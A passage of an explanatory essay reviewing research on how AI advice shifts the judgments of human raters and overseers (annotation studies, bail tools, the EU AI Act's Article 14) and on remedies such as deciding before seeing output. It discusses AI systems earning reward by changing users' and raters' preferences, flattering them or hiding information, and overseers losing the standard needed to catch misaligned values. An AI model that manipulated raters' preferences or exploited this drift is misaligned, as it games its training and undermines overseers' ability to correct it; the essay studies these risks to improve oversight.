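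In the model, nothing reminds overseers of their old standard. Suppose the law or their colleagues also pulled them 10% of the way back to 0 each round. The overseer and the AI would still converge, but both would then drift back toward 0, eventually getting about 8% closer each round. People sometimes correct themselves. In Glickman and Sharot's study, people judging sets of faces on their own called 57% of the sets sad in the first block but 52% in later ones.

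The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the AI never exaggerates what it learns. Glickman and Sharot's AI did exaggerate, which they traced to noisy labels. When they trained it on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every set sad. Ratings on value questions are noisy too. Even if a reward model correctly learned that raters prefer one kind of answer 53% of the time, the final stage of training would push the language model towards that kind of answer.

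### When suggested labels become the benchmark

Experiments on data labelling show how far people's judgments move towards an AI's in a single round. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 people to do a task with no single right answer. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support. They decided which of 20 themes each excerpt expressed, such as mistrust or a wish to get back to normal. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

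Some annotators worked without help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as a plain list, as a list attributed to AI, or as answers already highlighted. The majority chose only 40% of GPT-4's themes when annotators saw no suggestions, but 81% to 87% when they did, depending on the format.

The annotators don't seem to have clicked through carelessly. Those who saw suggestions spent longer on each excerpt than those who didn't, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed comprehension checks no more often and felt more confident about their answers.

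Schroeder and colleagues then tested GPT-4 against each set of human labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model for missing labels and for adding wrong ones. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

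The content of the labels changed too. People working alone found the theme of basing decisions on data in four excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. A health department using the second set of labels could conclude that data mattered much more to New Yorkers than the first set suggests.

Some of this change may have been an improvement. Anyone checking an excerpt against 20 themes will miss some, and a suggestion can point out a theme they missed. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show how often this happened. But even if every added label was right, the score of 0.79 would not show how well GPT-4 matches the judgments of people working alone.

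The annotators also had no special knowledge of the subject, and experts might be harder to sway. In a study of 18 people, novices' labels matched the AI's more closely than experienced researchers' did (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*), though Wang and colleagues call this comparison exploratory.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested a more value-laden task, labelling hate speech, and concluded that hints from a model had a negligible influence. Annotators labelled samples with the hints, then labelled 500 new samples without them. Their agreement with one another was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

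That conclusion is too strong, because the annotators who worked without hints had used them earlier. If they had absorbed the model's idea of hate speech, they would have kept applying it, as people in the tissue experiments kept making the AI's errors after it was gone. Annotators who had never seen the hints would have made a better comparison. The test also measured how often annotators agreed with one another, not how often they agreed with the model.

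### Raters who repeat the model's mistakes

An answer key lets researchers tell whether people who follow an AI are learning from it or copying its errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, including questions about deception, fairness, unsafe plans and emotional intelligence.

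Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. In the first, the AI suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. In the second, it divided the question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters and compared it with the answer key.

| | Alone | With suggested answers | With the question divided up |
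|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% correct | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the first AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions the second AI got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Raters with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors but were more accurate on the questions the AI got right, by 7 points with the first kind of help and 12 with the second, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues warn that if assistance leads people to repeat a model's errors, human-reviewed feedback may still reward wrong or unsafe behaviour.

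Raters had particular trouble with the emotional intelligence questions. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list found the right answer only 16% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. They can't have been deferring to the AI's ranking, because the researchers hid it and shuffled the answers. Perhaps the AI gave more convincing reasons for its top answer, or perhaps people tend to choose the same wrong answers as the AI.

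On the fairness questions, however, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions are observational and do not prove that the help caused the differences.

AI laboratories have run into a related problem when asking the public about values. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to prompts such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. OpenAI used their responses in drafting proposals for its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

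Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria "may anchor responses". Participants ranked the answers before they saw the criteria, so the criteria could not have affected their first ranking, but each person did up to 20 prompts, so the criteria could have affected later ones. Scores based on all the criteria predicted which answers people preferred a little over 60% of the time, both for returning participants and for new ones who had never seen the criteria. This is mildly reassuring because it shows that the criteria reflect more than the habits of the people who rated them. To measure the anchoring, the researchers would need a group who wrote criteria from scratch.

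### Earlier and later preferences

The AI's influence discussed so far has been a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can also reward an AI for changing people's preferences, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Suppose the AI can either show Bob a conspiracy theory in each of three rounds or do nothing, which scores zero. Whether it should show them depends on whether they are scored by Bob's original values or by the values he has after seeing the first one.

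| Whose preferences count | Three conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case can also describe influence that most people would welcome, such as an AI introducing a reluctant teenager to opera. Many people would side with the teenager's later self, who loves it, even if it seems obvious that the AI should listen to the earlier Bob. No one can tell from the scores whether a change of mind was an education or a corruption. Asking the person doesn't help either, since the earlier and later selves give different answers. Whoever designs the training has to decide which self to listen to, and that is a value judgment.

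Always siding with a person's earlier preferences causes problems too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot user, Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained on those early preferences would keep encouraging that thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

A more cautious rule would let the AI act only if every version of the person preferred the result to having no AI. This would protect Bob, but it could stop an AI from doing anything useful when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious.

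They compare standard RLHF to the last row of the table, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can therefore earn a high rating by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. But standard RLHF rewards one answer at a time, so a model gains little from changing the standards a rater will apply to later answers. Training on long conversations would give it more opportunity and more incentive to do so.

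Technical work on preferences that change over time has to make the same choice, often without discussing it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" as a source of error and recommends controlling it with calibration tasks and regular audits. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) instead treats the newest preferences as the target and proposes a training method that gives older ratings less weight. That makes sense if people have changed their minds for good reasons, but if the AI changed their minds, the method discounts the best record of what they thought before.

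The same difficulty arises when a bail tool learns from the decisions of a judge it advises. Suppose the judge's threshold for detention falls from 60% to 53%. The new threshold may be wiser if the judge lowered it after hearing from victims of crime, but it is much harder to defend if it fell because the tool kept recommending detention. The tool's developer would see identical decisions either way. Even the judge's sincere approval of the new threshold would not settle which one the tool should learn, because the judge acts for the public.

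Retraining the tool regularly would not necessarily fix a bad change. Carroll and colleagues note that once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new ratings will confirm the old mistake.

### The missing evidence on repeated rounds

No published experiment seems to have followed the same raters on a question of values while developers repeatedly retrained a model on their ratings. The labelling studies cover only the AI's influence on people. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI on people's judgments and then studied its influence on other people, but they did not retrain it on the judgments of those it had influenced, and their task was about faces rather than values.

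The most developed account of the full loop is theoretical. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people estimating the same unknown quantity. They keep gathering their own evidence and also consult an AI that learns from all of them. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that person already believed.

Let *n* be the number of people, *u* the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and *v* the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that if *nuv* is greater than 1, the group never settles on the truth. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. New evidence keeps arriving, but the group's confidence in its recycled beliefs grows faster than the evidence accumulates. This result is bleaker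 than that of the simple model, in which even a weak pull towards the old standard eventually restored it. However, it concerns a factual estimate with a correct answer, and the researchers note that people tend to give less weight to each voice in a larger group.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 chatbots playing people with opinions taken from an internet forum. The opinions converged, but the chatbots were told to trust an authority and may be easier to persuade than people are. The researchers also found lasting drops in the variety of concepts in real users' messages to GPT models after new versions were released, though variety sometimes rose over time. These were ordinary users rather than paid raters, and a new version can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe.

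Existing rating data can't show whether raters' standards have changed. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, RLHF datasets usually include the prompts, the answers and the raters' choices, and often the times of those choices. The datasets do not reliably identify the rater, and they usually leave out what the rater had seen before. If ratings in such a dataset change over a year, the raters may have changed their standards, but the company may also have hired different raters or shown them different answers.

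A company that trains models could test whether its raters absorb a model's values by having them judge the same set of answers after every round of training and comparing their judgments with those of people who had not used the model. The results would provide a measured figure to replace the 20% in the illustrative model. The true figure is unknown and could be 2% or zero.

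## Whether influenced overseers can still catch misaligned values

Courts, agencies and AI developers often treat an overseer's approval as a sign that a tool's decisions are acceptable. If the tool has influenced the overseer, that sign is worth less. A sceptic about human oversight could argue from three premises:

1. To catch misaligned values, an overseer needs a standard that the tool did not supply.
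2. Using the tool moves the overseer's decisions towards the tool's.
3. Overseers do not notice the movement.

The sceptic concludes that an overseer's approval is weak evidence that the tool's values are sound.

This argument has a gap, because an overseer's decisions can change while their standard stays the same. For example, a judge who follows the tool for fear of blame can still see that its cut-off is too low. To show that overseers lose that ability, the sceptic needs evidence that their standards change too. That evidence is thinner, and the best of it comes from Green and Chen's loan experiment and from chatbot conversations that changed moral judgments for two weeks.

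### Standards outside the overseer's head

An overseer needs an independent standard, but not necessarily a personal one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, expect overseers to intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. Using a tool may change an overseer's professional judgment, but it can't change a statute or a published promise. An overseer with no opinion about fairness could still have found that the hiring system described earlier missed its maker's 80% standard.

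Written standards often leave the hardest question to the overseer. If a law lets judges detain anyone who poses an "unacceptable" risk, a judge still has to decide whether a 50% risk is unacceptable, and may use a threshold learned from the tool being checked. Checking a tool against its maker's own standard also can't reveal a flaw in that standard.

### A hundred disputed cases

The second premise is true in most of the studies, but how far overseers move matters a lot. Suppose a judge detains defendants whose risk is above 60%, while a tool recommends detention above 40%. In a caseload of 2,000, 100 defendants have risks spread evenly between those two thresholds, and the judge agrees with the tool about everyone else. Unaided, the judge would release all 100, while the tool recommends detaining them. A judge whose threshold has moved a share *m* of the way towards the tool's still disagrees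 with it in 100(1 − *m*) cases.

| How far the judge has moved | Judge's threshold | Disputed cases the judge still overrides | Overrides as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 100 | 5% |
| A quarter of the way | 55% | 75 | 3.75% |
| Halfway | 50% | 50 | 2.5% |
| 90% of the way | 42% | 10 | 0.5% |

Virginia's judges moved about a quarter of the way towards their tool's treatment of young defendants. A judge who moved that far in this example would detain 25 people wrongly by the original standard but would still object 75 times, which should be enough to alert anyone looking. If the judge moved 90% of the way, only ten objections would remain in 2,000 cases, and a supervisor could easily dismiss them as mistakes.

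The remaining objections also make the problem look smaller than it is. A judge who has moved a quarter of the way toward the tool's cut-off objects to detaining people below 55% but not above it. An auditor who studied these overrides would conclude that the cut-off should be 55%. If the agency then reset the tool to 55%, the judge would stop objecting, even though the judge's original standard was 60%.

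Deference leaves a different pattern. A judge who keeps the 60% threshold but defers in a random quarter of the disputed cases also objects 75 times, but these objections are spread from 40% to 60%, so an auditor could work out the original standard from them. Real records would be messier because judges' risk estimates vary. A judge who feared blame would also leave the same pattern as one whose values had changed.

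An average can also hide differences between overseers. If one judge in four adopted the tool's cut-off completely and the others did not move, the average shift would still be a quarter of the way to the tool's cut-off. Three-quarters of the judges could then see the full extent of the misalignment, which is much better than every judge moving a little.

The example also shows how much evidence an approval provides. Suppose an auditor thinks the tool's cut-off is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and learns only that the judge agreed with the tool about one defendant in the disputed range. If the cut-off is 60%, the judge was certain to agree. If it is 40%, a judge who has moved a quarter of the way towards it had a 25% chance of agreeing. The auditor's confidence that the cut-off is 60% should then rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. For a judge who has moved 90% of the way, it should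 rise only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Agreement about a defendant outside the range is no evidence, because the judge would agree with either cut-off.

So the sceptic's conclusion holds for overseers who have moved most of the way toward the AI's values, but approval from an overseer who has moved a quarter of the way is still some evidence that a tool is sound, if it covers cases where sound and misaligned tools would differ.

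### Whether noticing would help

The third premise has reasonable support because people gave unreliable accounts of the AI's influence on them in both the trolley experiment and the study of European hiring and banking professionals. But neither study compared working overseers' stated thresholds with their past decisions.

Overseers who noticed that their standards had shifted might not be able to correct for it. A judge who suspects that the tool has lowered their threshold still has to work out by how much. Knowing that a tool is faulty isn't enough. In one of the tissue experiments, most participants noticed the AI's errors, and many went on to repeat them. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

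Someone else may notice what the overseer misses. Researchers could measure the shift in Virginia without relying on judges to report it, because court records dated from before the tool was introduced.

### Telling learning from absorption

Moving towards a tool's values can be an improvement, for instance if the judge had been giving too little thought to victims of crime. Whether the change is absorption or learning depends on whether the tool is right, and we can't infer that just from the fact that the tool prompted the change or is well designed.

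Researchers could avoid both assumptions by giving one group of judges a tool with a 40% cut-off and a similar group a tool with an 80% cut-off, then showing both groups the same cases. Suppose all the judges start with a threshold of 60%, and the first group ends up at 55% and the second at 65%. At least one group must have moved away from the right threshold, wherever it lies. If the judges were responding to the merits of each cut-off, they should have moved further towards the one with better reasons behind it.

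Some chatbot experiments already have this structure. ChatGPT's advice swayed people both for and against pushing the stranger off the bridge, and chatbots that argued from rules or from consequences each moved people towards that way of reasoning. This suggests that people followed the adviser more than the merits of each case, but it doesn't prove it, because someone who hears only one side can sensibly move towards it.

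Swapping the tools would help to settle this, because both groups of judges would then have seen the case for both cut-offs. If they were learning, their standards should end up roughly the same whichever tool they used first. If the groups still differed, the order in which they used the tools would be shaping their standards, even though that order has nothing to do with how much risk justifies jail.

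Varying the reasons given with the advice would also help. People who learn from an argument should change their views less when the argument is missing or bad. In the bridge experiment, participants changed their views at least as much without an argument, although absurd reasons did weaken the effect of the advice about the uncle's laptop.

These tests examine how a judge came to change thresholds. They don't show which threshold is right, because a judge can reach a better one for no good reason or a worse one after careful thought.

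### When the overseer starts out wrong

The example of the disputed cases depends on the judge's original threshold being correct. If the public would want a threshold of 40%, the judge was wrong in all 100 disputed cases, and moving a quarter of the way there corrects 25 of them. Some overseers do start with poor standards. Green cites evidence that US judges often make more punitive decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

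A flawed overseer can still be a useful check if their flaws differ from the tool's. Suppose a tool applies the wrong values in 20% of cases, and the overseer, working alone, does so in 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the overseer will rightly object in 70% of the tool's bad cases (14% of all cases) and wrongly object in 30% of its good ones (24% of all cases).

Most of this overseer's objections are mistaken, so always acting on them would be a bad idea. But someone who reviewed them carefully could use them to find most of the tool's misaligned values. An overseer who had absorbed those values would give the reviewer no objections to examine.

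### From risk scores to systems that argue and act

Most of the evidence about working overseers comes from tools that give a score or a short recommendation on a single kind of decision. General AI systems can also argue for their recommendations, answer questions about them and carry out tasks in many fields.

Some of the findings probably carry over. People fear being blamed for ignoring official advice that turns out to be right, however the system produced it, and this fear may grow as AI systems gain a reputation for being right. People should also still be willing to follow a bare moral recommendation, since those experiments used text from a general chatbot. Gradual drift is plausible because consistent errors seem to encourage it, and a general model used in thousands of offices may have the same bias in all of them.

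The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, and so is the resistance that some overseers showed. Virginia's courts had been sentencing young people for years before they had the score, and hotline workers in Allegheny County could listen to the caller. A manager who approves an AI system's plan for an unfamiliar task may have no earlier threshold to use. The manager may also know about the task mainly from the system's own summary, and would then be judging the system by information it supplied.

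Disputed cases also become harder to count when the AI is an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. An agent may make dozens of small choices before anyone sees the result, and no single cut-off applies to them. Gaube and colleagues list agents as a new challenge for oversight, along with opaque models whose performance changes over time.

General systems have an advantage over a risk score because their arguments can show users what they prioritize. A judge who sees only the word "detain" can't tell that the cut-off behind it is 40%, but a user whose chatbot argues for selling the laptop online can see that the advice puts money ahead of a promise. The user can then object to that priority and ask for the opposing argument. Participants in the laptop experiments couldn't do this because the researchers had written the advice into the study. The ability to argue may also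 make general systems more influential than a score, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Of the 41 oversight policies Ben Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection, a conclusion close to the sceptic's.

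An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites many studies in which they don't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, although policymakers hope explanations will make oversight more meaningful.

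Green also argues that oversight policies make bad tools look safe and shift the blame for them onto front-line staff. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the department's leaders and the system's vendors responsible because they chose to deploy it.

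*State v. Loomis* illustrates both problems. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would supposedly have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool can only improve decisions by changing some of them. The ruling also depends on knowing what a judge would have decided without the tool, which people in the trolley experiment could not reliably do even for their own decisions.

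Green cites the experiments with judges, law students and laypeople as evidence that risk scores make people give more weight to risk, but only Green and Chen's loan result offers much support for that. The rest of Green's case doesn't depend on this claim, because people who override badly are poor protection even if their values never change.

Later evidence on overrides is mixed. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, but overrides in Wisconsin prevented some needless cash bail.

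### Review before anyone uses the tool

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify that use in writing. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be ruled out. For the others, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make decisions that need little discretion. People would make the decisions that need a lot of discretion, and would use the algorithm only if research showed that it helped them.

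The agency would also have to show that its overseers could do their job. Researchers would test the algorithm with laypeople in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and the agency would adopt it only if the results were good. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

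This review would be especially useful against misaligned values because of its timing. If a council debates a 40% cut-off before the court adopts the tool, the tool hasn't yet shifted any judge's standard, and the council's minutes record what people thought at the time. A later review would be somewhat less useful if it relied on officials who had used the tool for years.

The laboratory tests could show that a tool changes decisions immediately, but they would be less useful for detecting absorption, which might take years. Green would also have agencies monitor overrides and check whether the algorithm erodes the "moral agency" of their staff. Counting overrides would miss a judge who had fully absorbed the tool's threshold, and Green does not explain how to measure moral agency. Democratic approval has a weakness too, because a majority may be happy with a cut-off that treats a minority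 badly.

Some of the disagreement about human oversight arises because people define the term differently. Green uses it for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces an output. Gaube and colleagues also include developers who look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers who enforce rules. They accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but they treat this as a reason to design it better. Developers and compliance officers can spot biases that no single decision reveals, but they would help with a change in front-line staff's values only if they kept a standard separate from the staff's. For example, developers who judged a tool by how often staff objected to it would inherit any shift in the staff's standards.

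The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, takes a position between these two. It accepts that oversight sometimes works and recommends randomised trials of each high-risk application to find out when. Under this proposal, nobody should deploy a system in the form tested if overseers could not prevent its biases.

In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) propose strengthening the overseers instead. They argue that current rules depend on a capacity for ethical discernment that many people lack, and that schools and professional training should develop it. The paper is conceptual and does not test whether such training helps people resist a tool's influence.

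A simpler reply to Green is that 75 objections are better than none. Green would not let algorithms decide everything, so the dispute is mainly about how much a person's presence should reassure an agency.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Human oversight is now one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The official text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as it stood on 27 July 2026, places the main duty on a system's makers. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

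- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a stop.

Organisations that use the systems also have a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

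None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but delayed its application until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

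Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a European court could keep using an older risk tool until that date without meeting Article 14. The same regulation also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

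The European Commission's draft guidelines address one of the loopholes that worried Green. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they make clear that adding a human does not stop a system from counting as high-risk. As of May 2026, guidance on how to comply with the high-risk rules was still to come, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

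Article 14 does not mention changes in an overseer's own values. The provision on automation bias comes closest, but it concerns "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A judge who has absorbed a tool's 40% threshold for detention is not relying on its output, because they would read the file and reach the same decision without it. The judge would not notice a malfunction either, because a tool built to recommend detention above 40% is working as designed.

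A regulator could read the article more broadly. The article demands effective oversight, and overseers arguably can't provide it if a tool gradually changes what they regard as a violation of someone's rights. To enforce this reading, the regulator would need a way to measure that change. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge even to define when overseers recognise automation bias, which is a narrower problem.

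## Ways to keep the overseer's judgment independent

Article 14 requires effective oversight but leaves organisations to work out how to keep an overseer's judgment independent of the tool. The right method depends on how the tool influences the overseer. Recording a decision before seeing the tool's recommendation prevents a judge from simply deferring to it, but doesn't remove a threshold the judge has already absorbed from the tool.

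The best experiments on these remedies used factual questions, because researchers need known correct answers to tell useful agreement from harmful agreement. Much less of the evidence concerns values.

### Deciding before seeing the output

The simplest remedy is to have the overseer read the file and record a decision before seeing the tool's output, after which the overseer may revise. This is meant to prevent deference and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The record also shows how far the tool moved the overseer. If a judge puts a defendant's risk at 40%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 45%, the judge has moved a quarter of the way to the tool's score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists this kind of measure, called the weight of advice, among the ways to quantify reliance.

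*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two times for showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information alongside the X-ray, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The first group reported 71% of the flagged findings, and the second group reported 65%.

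The flag itself influenced radiologists. A finding at 61% confidence is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, but only the first was flagged. Radiologists who saw everything at once were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the flagging threshold than one just below it. For those who diagnosed first, the difference was 11 points.

Diagnosing first reduced both harmful and useful agreement. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with 34% of the AI's wrong answers and 94% of its right ones, compared with 38% and 96% for the others. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, was 60 points for those who diagnosed first and 58 for the others, which is no real difference in so small a study. The radiologists missed useful corrections because they rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional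 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

A larger experiment found a bigger benefit. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. These obstacles cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting.

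On the questions the AI got wrong, people working without it still did best. They found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people who faced an obstacle and 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Across all questions, accuracy was 57% with an obstacle and 56% with immediate suggestions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67% with an obstacle. The obstacles kept people from using some of the AI's useful help, but did not lower their overall accuracy.

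Overseers may abandon an accurate first judgment after seeing the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) imitated a risk tool from Catalan prisons, where officials see the tool's assessment and then confirm or modify it. In their first experiment, 150 people read testimony about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

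The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or modify it. Afterwards, only 43% of them were right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. Few people in either group accepted the AI's answer outright; many chose "medium" instead. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again improved the initial judgment but not the final one.

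An agency therefore has to use the first judgment as well as collect it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide, the AI should offer a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee should settle any disagreement. This preserves the chance of a useful correction but requires paying more people.

The form should also let overseers record that they can't decide. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy restored some of that willingness.

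A more basic limit of deciding first is that overseers remember earlier cases. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted risk most accurately when they made one prediction before seeing the risk score and another afterwards. Even their first predictions were better than those of people who never saw any scores, apparently because they had learned from the earlier scores. People can also learn a tool's biases, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment.

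Asking overseers to make a first judgment in every case before they see the AI's output also takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A court could instead ask judges for a first judgment only in a random sample of cases, as long as they learn which cases are in the sample before they see any output.

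### Evidence in place of a verdict

An AI can also help people without telling them what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this the raters saw.

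The study focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant's verdicts were right for about 60% of these, while unaided raters were right about 69% of the time. Showing raters only search results and quotations, not the assistant's verdict, raised their accuracy to 73%. When the verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 62% without the evidence and 64% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

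Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict as well produced the usual trade-off. Accuracy rose to 86% when the assistant was right but fell significantly below the unaided level when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned raters in several places that the assistant could mislead them. Raters who saw only the evidence were about seven points less accurate when the assistant was right, but they avoided copying its errors. The result fits a warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer.

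The benefit of the evidence did not last. By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the verdict and the assistant's confidence made them less accurate. Professional overseers get far more practice than these raters did.

Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters two arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This avoided over-reliance but did not help when the assistant was right, possibly because there was too much text and raters ignored it.

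Evidence-only displays might work differently for values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, which is a reason to leave the conclusion out. But whoever selects the evidence can still influence how people weigh it. A bail summary that lists every missed court date and omits the defendant's job and children favours detention without recommending it. Jain and colleagues could measure over-reliance because the sentences in their study had right answers, and they note that there may be no good way to establish right answers for questions of moral reasoning.

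### Scores and flags without recommendations

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a display that left out the recommendation of an AI biased by race and religion. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and decided each time whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

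Some participants had no AI. Others had a fair AI or one that more often suggested calling the police for Black or Muslim men. Half of the AI users saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other half saw only a flag for risk of violence in the same cases.

Without an AI, participants showed no significant bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Both ratios were slightly higher for non-experts. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean calling the police on about 40% of Black men. The biased flags produced no significant racial or religious gap among clinicians or non-experts, but the estimate for clinicians and Black men is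 too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the recommendations.

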